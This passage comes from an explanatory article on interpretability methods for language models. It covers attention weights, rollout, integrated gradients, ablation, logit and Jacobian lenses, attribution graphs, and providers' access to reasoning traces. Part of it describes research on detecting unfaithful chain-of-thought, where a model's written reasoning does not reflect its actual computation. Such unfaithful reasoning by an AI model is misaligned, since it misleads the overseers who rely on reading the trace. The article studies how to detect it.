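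In BERT, the two kinds of picture differ sharply. The marker that separates two passages receives very large attention weights, but its vectors tend to be short in the heads that give it most weight, so it contributes little. Common words have shorter vectors than rare words but not noticeably lower attention weights, so BERT seems to reduce their contribution in the same way.

Length leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by measuring how far each term points the same way as the head's total output $o_i$:

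$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors element by element and adding up the products. The contribution weights add up to 1 but can be negative. If the first two vectors in the example point one way and the third points the opposite way, the total has length 0.03 + 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.43, and the weights are about 0.08, 1.13 and −0.21. The negative weight shows that the third token partly cancels the other two, which attention weights and lengths would not show.

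Cunningham and Cirone tested the measures on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K among other texts. They ranked the tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero at every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is good, zeroing only a few of its top tokens should make the predictions much worse. Raw attention gave the worst ranking in every model, multiplying by length improved it, and adding direction improved it most. The test slightly favours their measure, because it removes the vectors used to calculate it. Even so, it is the best evidence here that attention weights rank tokens poorly in models of this size.

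They excluded attention sinks from these removals and studied them separately. The first token's value vector is short, but it points away from the others. As they shrank it towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's predictions steadily got worse. A sink's small contribution can therefore matter by cancelling the combined effect of many weak attention weights.

### Following attention through the layers

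Even a perfect measure for one layer would miss the information that a position had already taken in from others in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace this information back to the input words. They average the heads in each layer to get one table $A^l$, mix it half and half with the identity table $I$ (which links each position only to itself), and multiply the layers together:

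$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^1$$

The $I$ term, weighted by one half, represents the part of the internal state that passes through a layer unchanged. Each number in $R$ is the sum, over all routes from an input token to a final position, of the product of the weights along each route.

In a two-layer model reading two tokens, suppose the second token puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on itself in layer 1. Averaging with the identity matrix $I$ changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. In layer 2 it puts 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself, which become 0.3 and 0.7. The first token's total share is the direct 0.3 from layer 2 plus the 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 that reached the second token in layer 1, or 0.58. The second token's share is the remaining 0.42.

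Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small six-layer transformer that is given a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared these effects with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout, and 0.70 for attention flow, a related method that treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes. On DistilBERT, a larger model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, they compared the three methods with gradients instead, and all three correlations were close to 0.1.

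Their small model could attend in both directions. They warn that rollout is biased towards the start of the text in GPT-style models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the two-token example, if the second token divides its attention evenly between the two in every layer, it keeps three quarters of its own share each time. After the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, it has 0.75¹², or about 3 per cent, and rollout assigns the other 97 per cent to the first token. Attention sinks make the bias worse. Rollout also ignores the value vectors. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), replacing a step that uses both attention and values with plain rollout made the scores agree less well with the effects of direct interventions.

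### Transformers Interpret, Captum and Inseq

Li and colleagues list Transformers Interpret beside BertViz, but Transformers Interpret colours words by attribution scores rather than attention weights. It calculates these scores from gradients using Captum, a library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, and its default method is integrated gradients. The coloured words are easy to mistake for a picture of attention, and a remark about the first example in the documentation, "I love you gets the most attention", encourages the mistake.

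A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input. That can mislead, because an input may have had a large effect on the way to its present value and no longer have any at the margin. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

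Here $f$ is the output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $t$ the fraction of the path covered. The scores for all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Changing the baseline can change the inputs' relative scores, as in the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the path is $(2t, 3t)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3t$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. For $x_2$, the average gradient is 1 and the distance is 3, so it also scores 3. With a baseline of (1, 1), the path is $(1 + t, 1 + 2t)$. The average gradients are 2 and 1.5 and the distances are 1 and 2, so $x_1$ scores 2 and $x_2$ scores 3. The plain gradient at (2, 3) instead ranks $x_1$ higher, with 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

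These answers are all valid because each addresses a different question, but pictures of coloured words are seldom labelled with the baseline the program used. For text, the inputs are the numbers in each token's starting vector, and the program adds up their scores to get one score per token. The baseline can be a vector of zeros, a padding token or another marker. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token, on the grounds that it is neutral and every generative model has one. Whatever the baseline, points along the path don't correspond to any text, because no token in the vocabulary lies halfway between, for example, "half" and an end marker.

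In one of the printed examples from Transformers Interpret, the model classifies "I love you, I like you" as positive, with "love" scoring 0.78 and "like" 0.19. The squares of all the scores add up to 1, so the program has evidently rescaled them. The rescaled scores show the relative importance of words within one text, but they cannot be compared between texts and no longer add up to the change in output.

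In another example, a model sorts a sentence about Apple's new Macbook and its "proprietary silicon chip computer" into finance, technology or sports. For technology, "silicon" scores 0.60 and the first "the" scores 0.50, but "computer" scores 0.03 and "chip" scores −0.20. A person would have highlighted "chip" and "computer". The model may have relied on "the", or the scoring method may be wrong, and only a test on the model can determine which.

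The tool's text explainers are for classifiers and for models that answer a question by marking a stretch of a given passage. Most of its documented examples use BERT and its relatives. Generated text needs a different method, because every new token is a separate prediction with its own set of scores. Inseq, another open-source library, is designed for this. For each generated token, it scores the influence of both the prompt and the text generated so far, and draws the result as a table with the generated tokens along one side. Including the earlier generated text is essential for a reasoning trace. When the clips trace reaches its final 72, the model has already written 72 several times, so those earlier copies may well get high scores and the 48 in the question a low one.

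### Ablating the highlighted words

Neither colour nor thickness can show by itself whether a word mattered. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes gradient-based scores as a cheap approximation to intervening in the network, and one that can be unreliable. The direct approach is ablation. For a model that answers the clips problem at once, it could go like this:

1. Choose one output to explain, such as the probability that the next token is the 7 of 72, and record it for the unchanged question.
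2. Take the few tokens with the highest scores, say the digits of 48 and "half".
3. Remove, replace or block them, and record the probability again.
4. Do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, with many different draws.
5. Repeat all this on many questions, and compare the average drop for highlighted tokens with the average drop for random ones.

Suppose the probability of the model's answer is 0.95 with the full text, 0.20 without the highlighted tokens, and about 0.90 without randomly chosen ones. In that case, the highlighted tokens matter to the answer. If removing random tokens also lowers the probability to 0.25, the model is reacting to damaged text, and the highlighting adds almost no information.

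It is also useful to keep only the highlighted tokens and remove the rest. Researchers call how much the output changes when the important tokens are removed comprehensiveness, and how closely it stays the same when only those tokens remain sufficiency. A highlight on "48" alone could pass the comprehensiveness test but fail the sufficiency test, because the model also needs "half" to calculate 72.

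#### Unnatural inputs

A question with words deleted is unlike most of what a model saw in training, so the drop may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of a particular fact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful score to predict the effects of input changes of a kind the model saw in training. By that standard, most deletion tests on ordinary models are invalid. The standard seems too strict for everyday use, but it is a good reason to prefer changes that leave a normal sentence.

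Changing 48 to 50 in the clips problem should change the answer from 72 to 75. Keeping 48 but changing "half as many" to "twice as many" should change it to 144. Changing Natalia's name should leave the answer the same. Such substitutions test more than deletion does, because we can work out what the new answer should be. A model that has memorised the problem might still write 72 after either of the first two changes.

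Blocking changes the network instead of the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights on a passage to zero in every head of a layer and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the first token leaves the other two with 0.73 and 0.27. The method does not remove information that later positions have already absorbed from the blocked passage. If the state at "altogether" already holds the 24, blocking "48" and "half" at the last step will not remove it.

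The same problem is visible in the text when the model has written out its working. By the end of the clips trace, 48 and 24 appear many times, so deleting them from the question alone may not change the answer. The tester must either have the model start again from the changed question or ablate the written steps as well, though ablating them raises further questions.

#### Fair comparisons

Comparing two highlighting methods requires removing the same amount of text for each. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a popular pair of tests doesn't do this, because the tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score. A method with an average score of 0.6 keeps about 12 words of a 20-word question, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about four. The first looks better at preserving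 the answer just because it keeps more of the question. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same share, and include random scores as a baseline. On Llama and Mistral models, their own method did well in tests that removed the important words, but no method was clearly best in tests that kept only those words.

*Noiser* (2025) reports similar faithfulness scores for integrated gradients, leave-one-out removal and several other established methods on language models, and higher scores for its own new method. It uses the tests that Huang and Chan criticise, so differences between the methods may partly reflect how many words each one kept. For someone choosing a tool, running an ablation on the pictures that matter seems safer than relying on published rankings.

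Single removals also miss redundancy, as Serrano and Smith's sports question shows. If either of two phrases is enough for the answer, removing just one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Testing every combination would reveal the redundancy, but *Matryoshka attribution* points out that the number of runs doubles with each additional component. A 30-token question has more than a billion combinations. In practice, people remove groups they have some reason to suspect, which a highlighted picture can help them identify.

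### Did the model ignore its examples?

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) present an attention map and an ablation side by side in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They argue that recent models no longer benefit from worked examples placed before a maths question and largely ignore them.

To illustrate this, they draw an attention map of a single head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, on one randomly selected GSM8K question. The examples are mostly blue, meaning low attention, while the question and instructions are brighter. An appendix adds maps of every layer, averaged over heads. The main map covers only one of several hundred heads, and the averages could hide a few heads that do draw on the examples.

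The caption gives a colour scale from 0 to 1, but the plotting procedure first takes the logarithm of each weight, so a weight of 0.5 is plotted as 0.95, 0.01 as 0.69 and 0.0001 as 0.39. Readers who take the colour for the weight itself will badly misjudge it. A blue region in the last layer also doesn't rule out that the examples influenced the answer, because the question's tokens come after the examples and may have picked up information from them in earlier layers.

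The accuracy results are much better evidence. Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word, then tested three Qwen2.5 models on the full test sets of GSM8K and the harder MATH. In most settings accuracy hardly fell. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced than with the intact examples. This ablation covers thousands of questions and supports the claim that these models do not need the content of the examples to answer correctly.

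The models may still be using the examples. Cheng and colleagues themselves find that examples change the format of the models' answers. They also report that Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight of them. Only 91 of the mistakes were on the same questions, so adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong. Together these are about 14 per cent of all the answers. Some of that switching might occur with any change to the prompt, so a fair test would compare it with the effect of adding irrelevant text of the same length.

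Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, did gain from the examples. An easy check would have been to draw the same attention map for one of them. If the examples looked just as blue in a model that benefits from them, the colour would not be evidence that Qwen2.5 ignores them.

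## Looking for intermediate steps inside the network

BertViz and Transformers Interpret use only tokens from the text as labels, so neither can show an intermediate result, such as 24, that the model never wrote. Li and colleagues' complaint that such tools miss higher-level reasoning is fair for these two. Other tools use labels that don't appear in the text, so they could show such a result, provided the label names something the model used.

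### Reading an internal state as words

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the conversion from internal state to next-token probabilities, which a transformer normally makes only after its last layer, and applies it to the earlier layers as well, giving a list of likely words for each. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, built a viewer around this method and write the conversion as

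$$P(\text{token}) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\; W\right)$$

where $x$ is the internal state, $d$ is how many numbers it contains, and $W$, the decoder, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The division puts states of different sizes on a common scale, and the multiplication scores how well the state matches each token.

Language models use a table of vectors to read input tokens and a table to choose output tokens. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same table for both, but Llama and Mistral do not. In models with separate tables, early layers are easier to read with the input table and late layers with the output table, so InTraVisTo blends the two by default. At layer 8 of 32, the blend is three quarters input and one quarter output. A user who changes this setting may see a different word in the same cell, although nothing in the network has changed.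 Tuned Lens, an alternative, trains a separate translation for each layer. Brunello and colleagues decided against it because InTraVisTo would then work only with models that had trained translations.

InTraVisTo draws the results as a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the most likely word, and a darker colour means a higher probability. The input token is at the bottom of each column, and the prediction for the next token is at the top. The user can also display only what a layer's attention or feed-forward part added.

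In Brunello and colleagues' main example, Mistral 7B has to reverse the digits of 13843234. It writes 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3 near the end. In the grid, the wrong 3 becomes likely about one layer later than the correct digits, and its probability stays lower. The feed-forward part of the fourth-last layer decodes to the correct 8, but the 3 persists through the final layer. They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to pass it on.

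They tested this by editing the state. The tool measures the state's component along the vector for "3", removes it and adds the same amount of the vector for "8". The model then wrote 432348313, which has the correct eight digits followed by an extra 3. But pushing a state towards "8" would probably produce an 8 whatever caused the original mistake, so the test is weak evidence about the cause.

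In the clips problem, a readout might show "48" in the lower layers and something like "24" further up. If a model gives each digit its own token, its vocabulary has no entry for 24, so the lens could show at most a "2". A missing word is also weak evidence that the model skipped a step, because a state can hold information in a form that the decoder does not pick up. Merin's warning applies to the words that do appear, since a number that looks like a result may be left over from the inputs.

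### Flow charts and important paths

InTraVisTo's other picture is a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which wider bands mean larger amounts. It starts from the prediction and works down through the layers, dividing the flow at each point according to the lengths of the vectors that meet there. The share that goes to attention in layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_{\text{att}}^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert \delta_{\text{att}}^{(l)}\rVert + \lVert x^{(l-1)}\rVert}$$

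where $\delta_{\text{att}}^{(l)}$ is what attention adds and $x^{(l-1)}$ is the state it adds to. If those vectors have lengths 1 and 9, a tenth of the flow goes to attention. The program then divides that tenth among the earlier positions by their attention weights, averaged over the heads. A position with half of the average weight receives 5 per cent of the flow.

This calculation shares two weaknesses with attention pictures. It measures length but not direction, and averaging can hide an important head. In the digit example, the block that decoded to 8 carried 1.7 per cent of the flow, while the other blocks in its layer each carried at least 1.8 per cent. The difference is too small to explain the error. The diagrams also get crowded, and the printed one covers only the last five of 32 layers.

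*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta, 2024) had already addressed the crowding. The tool treats the network as a graph whose points are internal states and whose connections are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. When the user picks a predicted token, the tool traces back from it layer by layer, estimates how much each connection contributed to the state above, and drops those below an adjustable threshold. The remaining route through the network is wider for some predictions than for others.

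Clicking a state shows its logit-lens words, and clicking a connection shows which head was mainly responsible. For each head, the tool draws a contribution map beside the attention map. Contributions add up to the head's importance at that step instead of to 1, so a head that does almost nothing looks faint. This avoids some of the false impressions that attention sinks give in BertViz.

One example comes close to showing an unwritten step. OPT-125m, a small model, has to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. The tool shows a feed-forward block in layer 10 promoting numbers above 32. The text never states that the war must end after it began, but this constraint is visible in the tokens the block promotes.

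The program calculates which paths were important without removing any of them. Tufanov and colleagues estimate that this is about 100 times faster than typical intervention methods. However, the paths it identifies are only candidates, which the user still has to test. The team tried the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters, and at release it supported GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which are all now old.

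### How an attribution graph is made

A neuron, a single number in the network, is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so labelling neurons one by one rarely gives a readable account. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by studying a substitute for the model. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the internal state at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate copying and penalises having many features active at once.

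Researchers trained 30 million features for Claude Haiku 3.5, of which about 235 are active on an average token. People label a feature by looking at passages where it is active and at the tokens it promotes. For instance, one feature might respond to Texas, and another might make the model more likely to write "Austin".

The substitute, or replacement model, is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test excluded easy cases by using only those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore copy the attention weights from the original and add error terms that make up the difference between the two models. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work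 in the same way.

The program then calculates links. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it acts on the target through all the direct routes between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and acts on a "say Austin" feature with weight 0.5. Its link is 2. If a "capital" feature adds 1.2 and another feature subtracts 0.7, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.5. Because the method holds attention weights fixed, these inputs simply add up.

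Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program then prunes the graph. It rescales the links into each feature so that their sizes add up to 1, multiplies them along every route to the output, and sums over the routes. This resembles attention rollout, but it runs between features instead of token positions. The program then removes features with little total influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, light pruning left 236 points, and the graph scored 0.87 on a measure of how much of the important input it accounts for. The default setting left 55 points and scored 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 points and scored 0.58.

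A person then merges features that play similar roles into groups, and draws the groups as labelled boxes with arrows. This diagram describes the replacement model, so researchers check it by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and seeing whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

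### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". A person would first think of Texas. That word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text doesn't show whether the model also took this step or had memorised a link between the two cities.

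The graph contains a group of "Texas" features. "Dallas" features feed into it, while "capital" features feed into a group that makes the model likelier to name some capital. These routes meet at "say Austin". The graph predicts what should happen when a group is suppressed, and the original model largely behaved accordingly:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and left "say a capital" almost unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
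- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

In the best test, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. When they then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This is much more convincing than a drop in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage might cause. The new answer was the one to expect if the label "Texas" was right, even though the text still said Dallas.

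Li and colleagues' complaint does not apply to every tool for looking inside a network, because this graph shows the intermediate result "Texas" in use. The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which means that the model used a shortcut and the two-step route at the same time. A diagram that showed only a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" would omit the shortcut.

Another of their examples looks more like planning. Asked to continue a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

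Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One set of features computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Another set estimates the sum at about 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong final digit. A model that added 48 and 24 this way would never carry the 1. If it then wrote out the sum in tens and units, as the clips trace does, a diagram of that text would show a different method from the one the network used.

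### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The researchers also warn against relying on the method for safety checks, because it could easily miss the computation that matters.

Error terms are one reason these graphs fail. They feed into the graph but have no inputs or labels of their own, so nothing before them can be traced. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for password-stealing software. Error terms made up nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words, so it could not show what had led to the refusal.

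Fixing attention also means that the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph links this output to the earlier "Sally" but omits the matching "Aunt" that led the head there. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these. For such prompts, an attention viewer shows something that the graph omits.

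The graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where the model answers because something has switched a feature off. Feature labels can be wrong too, even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check every pair of two-digit numbers. They at first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "6 plus 9".

Length is a more basic obstacle to studying reasoning traces. Each graph explains one output token and grows with the text before it. A full trace would need thousands of graphs, most of them covering far more text than the Dallas prompt.

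### What has changed since 2025

The tools are much easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models and a website at Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. The library can also carry out the interventions. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library needs a trained set of features for each model, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a separate library for training them.

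In ordinary use, the graphs still don't show how attention weights are computed. Both *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treat these weights as constants. Graph size is also still a constraint, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory.

Labelling has become far cheaper. Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from sample texts and sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a fuller one. They tested the method on graphs of the open model Gemma 2 2B answering 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. The method found a group for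 the unwritten state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them.

GPT-5 mini has the prompt and the likely answers while it sorts, and these alone might have led it to name a group "Texas". This is less of a worry because switching the groups off lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activity raised it. The 97 per cent still isn't comparable with Lindsey and colleagues' quarter, because Patel and colleagues chose a task on which the method was known to work. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also applied the program to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had another model pick the ten most promising graphs, of which they judged two interesting.

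In one of those two, the text reads "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continues with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active even though the text had not mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

Researchers have also begun to apply the graphs to written reasoning by choosing a few tokens to explain. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces the computation behind selected tokens and combines the results into one compact graph per sentence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws only what changed when developers trained an ordinary model to reason at length. Its graph for the word "Wait" suggests that the training made new use of representations the ordinary model already had. Similar graphs appeared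 when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typing error seemed to have confused it. A graph like this could help explain why the clips trace contains "Wait, let me double-check", but it would not show whether the check affected the answer.

### Readouts along a written trace

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow readouts through a whole trace. They use the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one. The Jacobian lens first estimates what the remaining layers usually do with a state, using the matrix

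$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \geq t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The fraction measures how the final state at position $t'$ responds to a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$. The sum covers the current position and all later ones, so the lens can pick up words the model is likely to write later. The average, $\mathbb{E}_t$, is over 1,000 short Wikipedia passages.

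Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and decoding the result in the usual way gives a list of words. The calculation also gives each word a direction at each layer, and together these directions are called J-space. A state that points along the direction for "Texas" makes the model more likely to write "Texas", now or later. Because $J_\ell$ is an average over ordinary text, it may miss a way the model uses a state only in one unusual prompt.

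Wang and colleagues divide each trace into five equal phases and average the states within each phase, layer by layer. They then compare pairs of traces that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful by earlier researchers, and look for the words whose directions best match the difference. They sort these words, which include "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess", into the categories of context, explanation, checking and reporting. In one collection, words about context stay prominent throughout the faithful traces, with more words about checking in the later phases and deeper layers. In the unfaithful traces, words about context fade early, and words about explanation and reporting dominate.

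This method uses internal states to show how a whole trace develops, which neither BertViz nor a single attribution graph can do. However, the words describe the style of reasoning rather than its content. Comparing answers to the same question deliberately cancels out the question's subject, so intermediate steps such as "24" or "Texas" would be removed too.

A program that used these patterns to tell faithful from unfaithful traces averaged about 0.74 in balanced accuracy, compared with about 0.65 for the best rival methods and 0.5 for guessing. But Wang and colleagues fed finished traces, including some by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B and recorded the internal states of those two models. For most of the traces, the method therefore measures how one model represents another's text. If two models had written the same words for different reasons, the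 readouts would have been identical. To show the computation that produced a trace, a user would have to run the lens on the model that wrote it.

### Models that reason without text

Some experimental models do their intermediate work in vectors and write only the answer. This leaves no written steps to show in a reasoning-flow diagram, so the only option is to visualise what happens inside the network. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examines one such design, called CODI. During training, the same network learns to solve problems both with written steps and with a fixed number of vectors instead (six in the main experiments). Training also pushes the network's internal state just before the answer to be the same in both cases.

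The test problems are chains of small calculations with known intermediate results. Each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 4, 15 and 3, the first step gives 4 × 15 + 1 = 61, which leaves a remainder of 11, and the second gives 11 × 3 + 1 = 34. A model that works step by step should represent the 11 somewhere inside the network before it answers.

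On problems with two steps, the logit lens showed the intermediate number at all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The researchers then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and copied in internal states from a correct run. Copying the state at the marker just before the vectors could restore every answer. Copying it at the first vector restored about 80 per cent, and at the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. At the other four vectors it restored none, although the number was still readable there. Someone looking only at the readouts would have concluded that all six vectors contributed to the answer.

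With three steps, both intermediate numbers appeared in the readouts. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two did, and giving the model more vectors did not make the others appear. When the divisor was a prime number such as 41, the model did much worse and the intermediate numbers did not appear.

Much of this is due to the arithmetic. With a divisor of 50, multiplying by 10 can leave only five remainders, so most of the information about the earlier number is lost. Multiplying by about 59 per cent of the possible inputs loses some information. The answer then depends mainly on the last few inputs, so the model can often do without the early steps. With a prime divisor, no step loses information, and the model would have to keep track of the whole chain.

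The model in these experiments has only three layers, and the problems are artificial, so larger models that reason in vectors may behave differently. In this model, intermediate numbers were missing on long chains with a divisor of 50 because it had found a shorter way to the answer, and with a prime divisor because it had mostly failed to learn the task.

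## Turning a reasoning trace into a diagram

Most reasoning models, except those like CODI that reason in vectors, write out their steps, and anyone who has the text can make a diagram of it. This takes five stages: obtaining the trace, cutting it into steps, labelling the steps, linking them and choosing a layout. At each stage a person, a program or another model makes decisions that the finished diagram rarely shows.

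### Obtaining the trace

Several leading providers withhold the full trace. An appendix to *When the Chain Breaks* lists what seven providers returned in March 2026, in their chat apps and through their APIs (the interfaces that other programs use). Raw reasoning is the text the model wrote, and a summary is a shorter account that the provider controls. The appendix lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as returning raw reasoning in both the app and the API. The other four showed only summaries in their apps. Their API entries are compared below with what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic's *Thinking* and xAI's *Model Capabilities* describe.

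| Provider | API entry in March 2026 | API access in the provider's own documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary (GPT-5) | Summary, only on request (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | Summary (Gemini 3) | Summary, only on request (Gemini 2.5 and 3) |
| Anthropic | Raw reasoning (Claude Opus 4) | Summary, only on request for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 |
| xAI | Nothing (Grok 3 and 4) | Summary for Grok 4.3, encrypted reasoning for Grok 4.7 |

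For ordinary customers, the Claude entry was wrong before the table appeared. In June 2025, Anthropic's *extended thinking* already stated that the API returned a summary for Claude 4 models, which include Opus 4. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, explains that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking. Customers who wanted the same from Claude 4 had to contact their account team. The mistake is easy to make because Claude's API puts the summary in a field called "thinking", and *When the Chain Breaks* gives a field of that name as an example of raw reasoning.

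Anthropic no longer offers a setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Users can get only a summary, which a different model writes. On Claude 5 and later models, the reasoning field comes back empty unless the user sets `display` to `"summarized"`. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is unreliable because several recent Claude models may refuse. The xAI entry is out of date. xAI returns encrypted reasoning, which users can't read and can only send back as context for a later turn.

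Diagramming a full trace therefore usually requires an open model. Felder and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 for ReTrace because few other reasoning models provide their full traces. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss also provides them, according to a user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

A diagram made from a summary shows the reasoning as another model rewrote it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary has five short lines: the name of Euclid's algorithm, three divisions and the answer, 21. The full trace may have been just as tidy, or it may have contained a false start that the summariser left out. *When the Chain Breaks* presents a diagram tool called ReasonDiag, which also accepts summaries, though with less detail.

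Users can at least estimate how much of the reasoning a summary leaves out. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens, and Anthropic bills for all of them. If a model used 6,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 300, a diagram of the summary is based on a text one twentieth as long as the original.

### Structure from the program or from the prompt

Some diagrams of "reasoning steps" show the structure of a program instead of a trace. In LangGraph, a developer writes a program as a graph whose boxes are pieces of code, many of which call a model, and whose arrows determine what runs next. A clips solver might have one box that solves the problem, another that checks the solution, and an arrow back to the first box if the check fails. LangGraph can draw this graph before any model has run.

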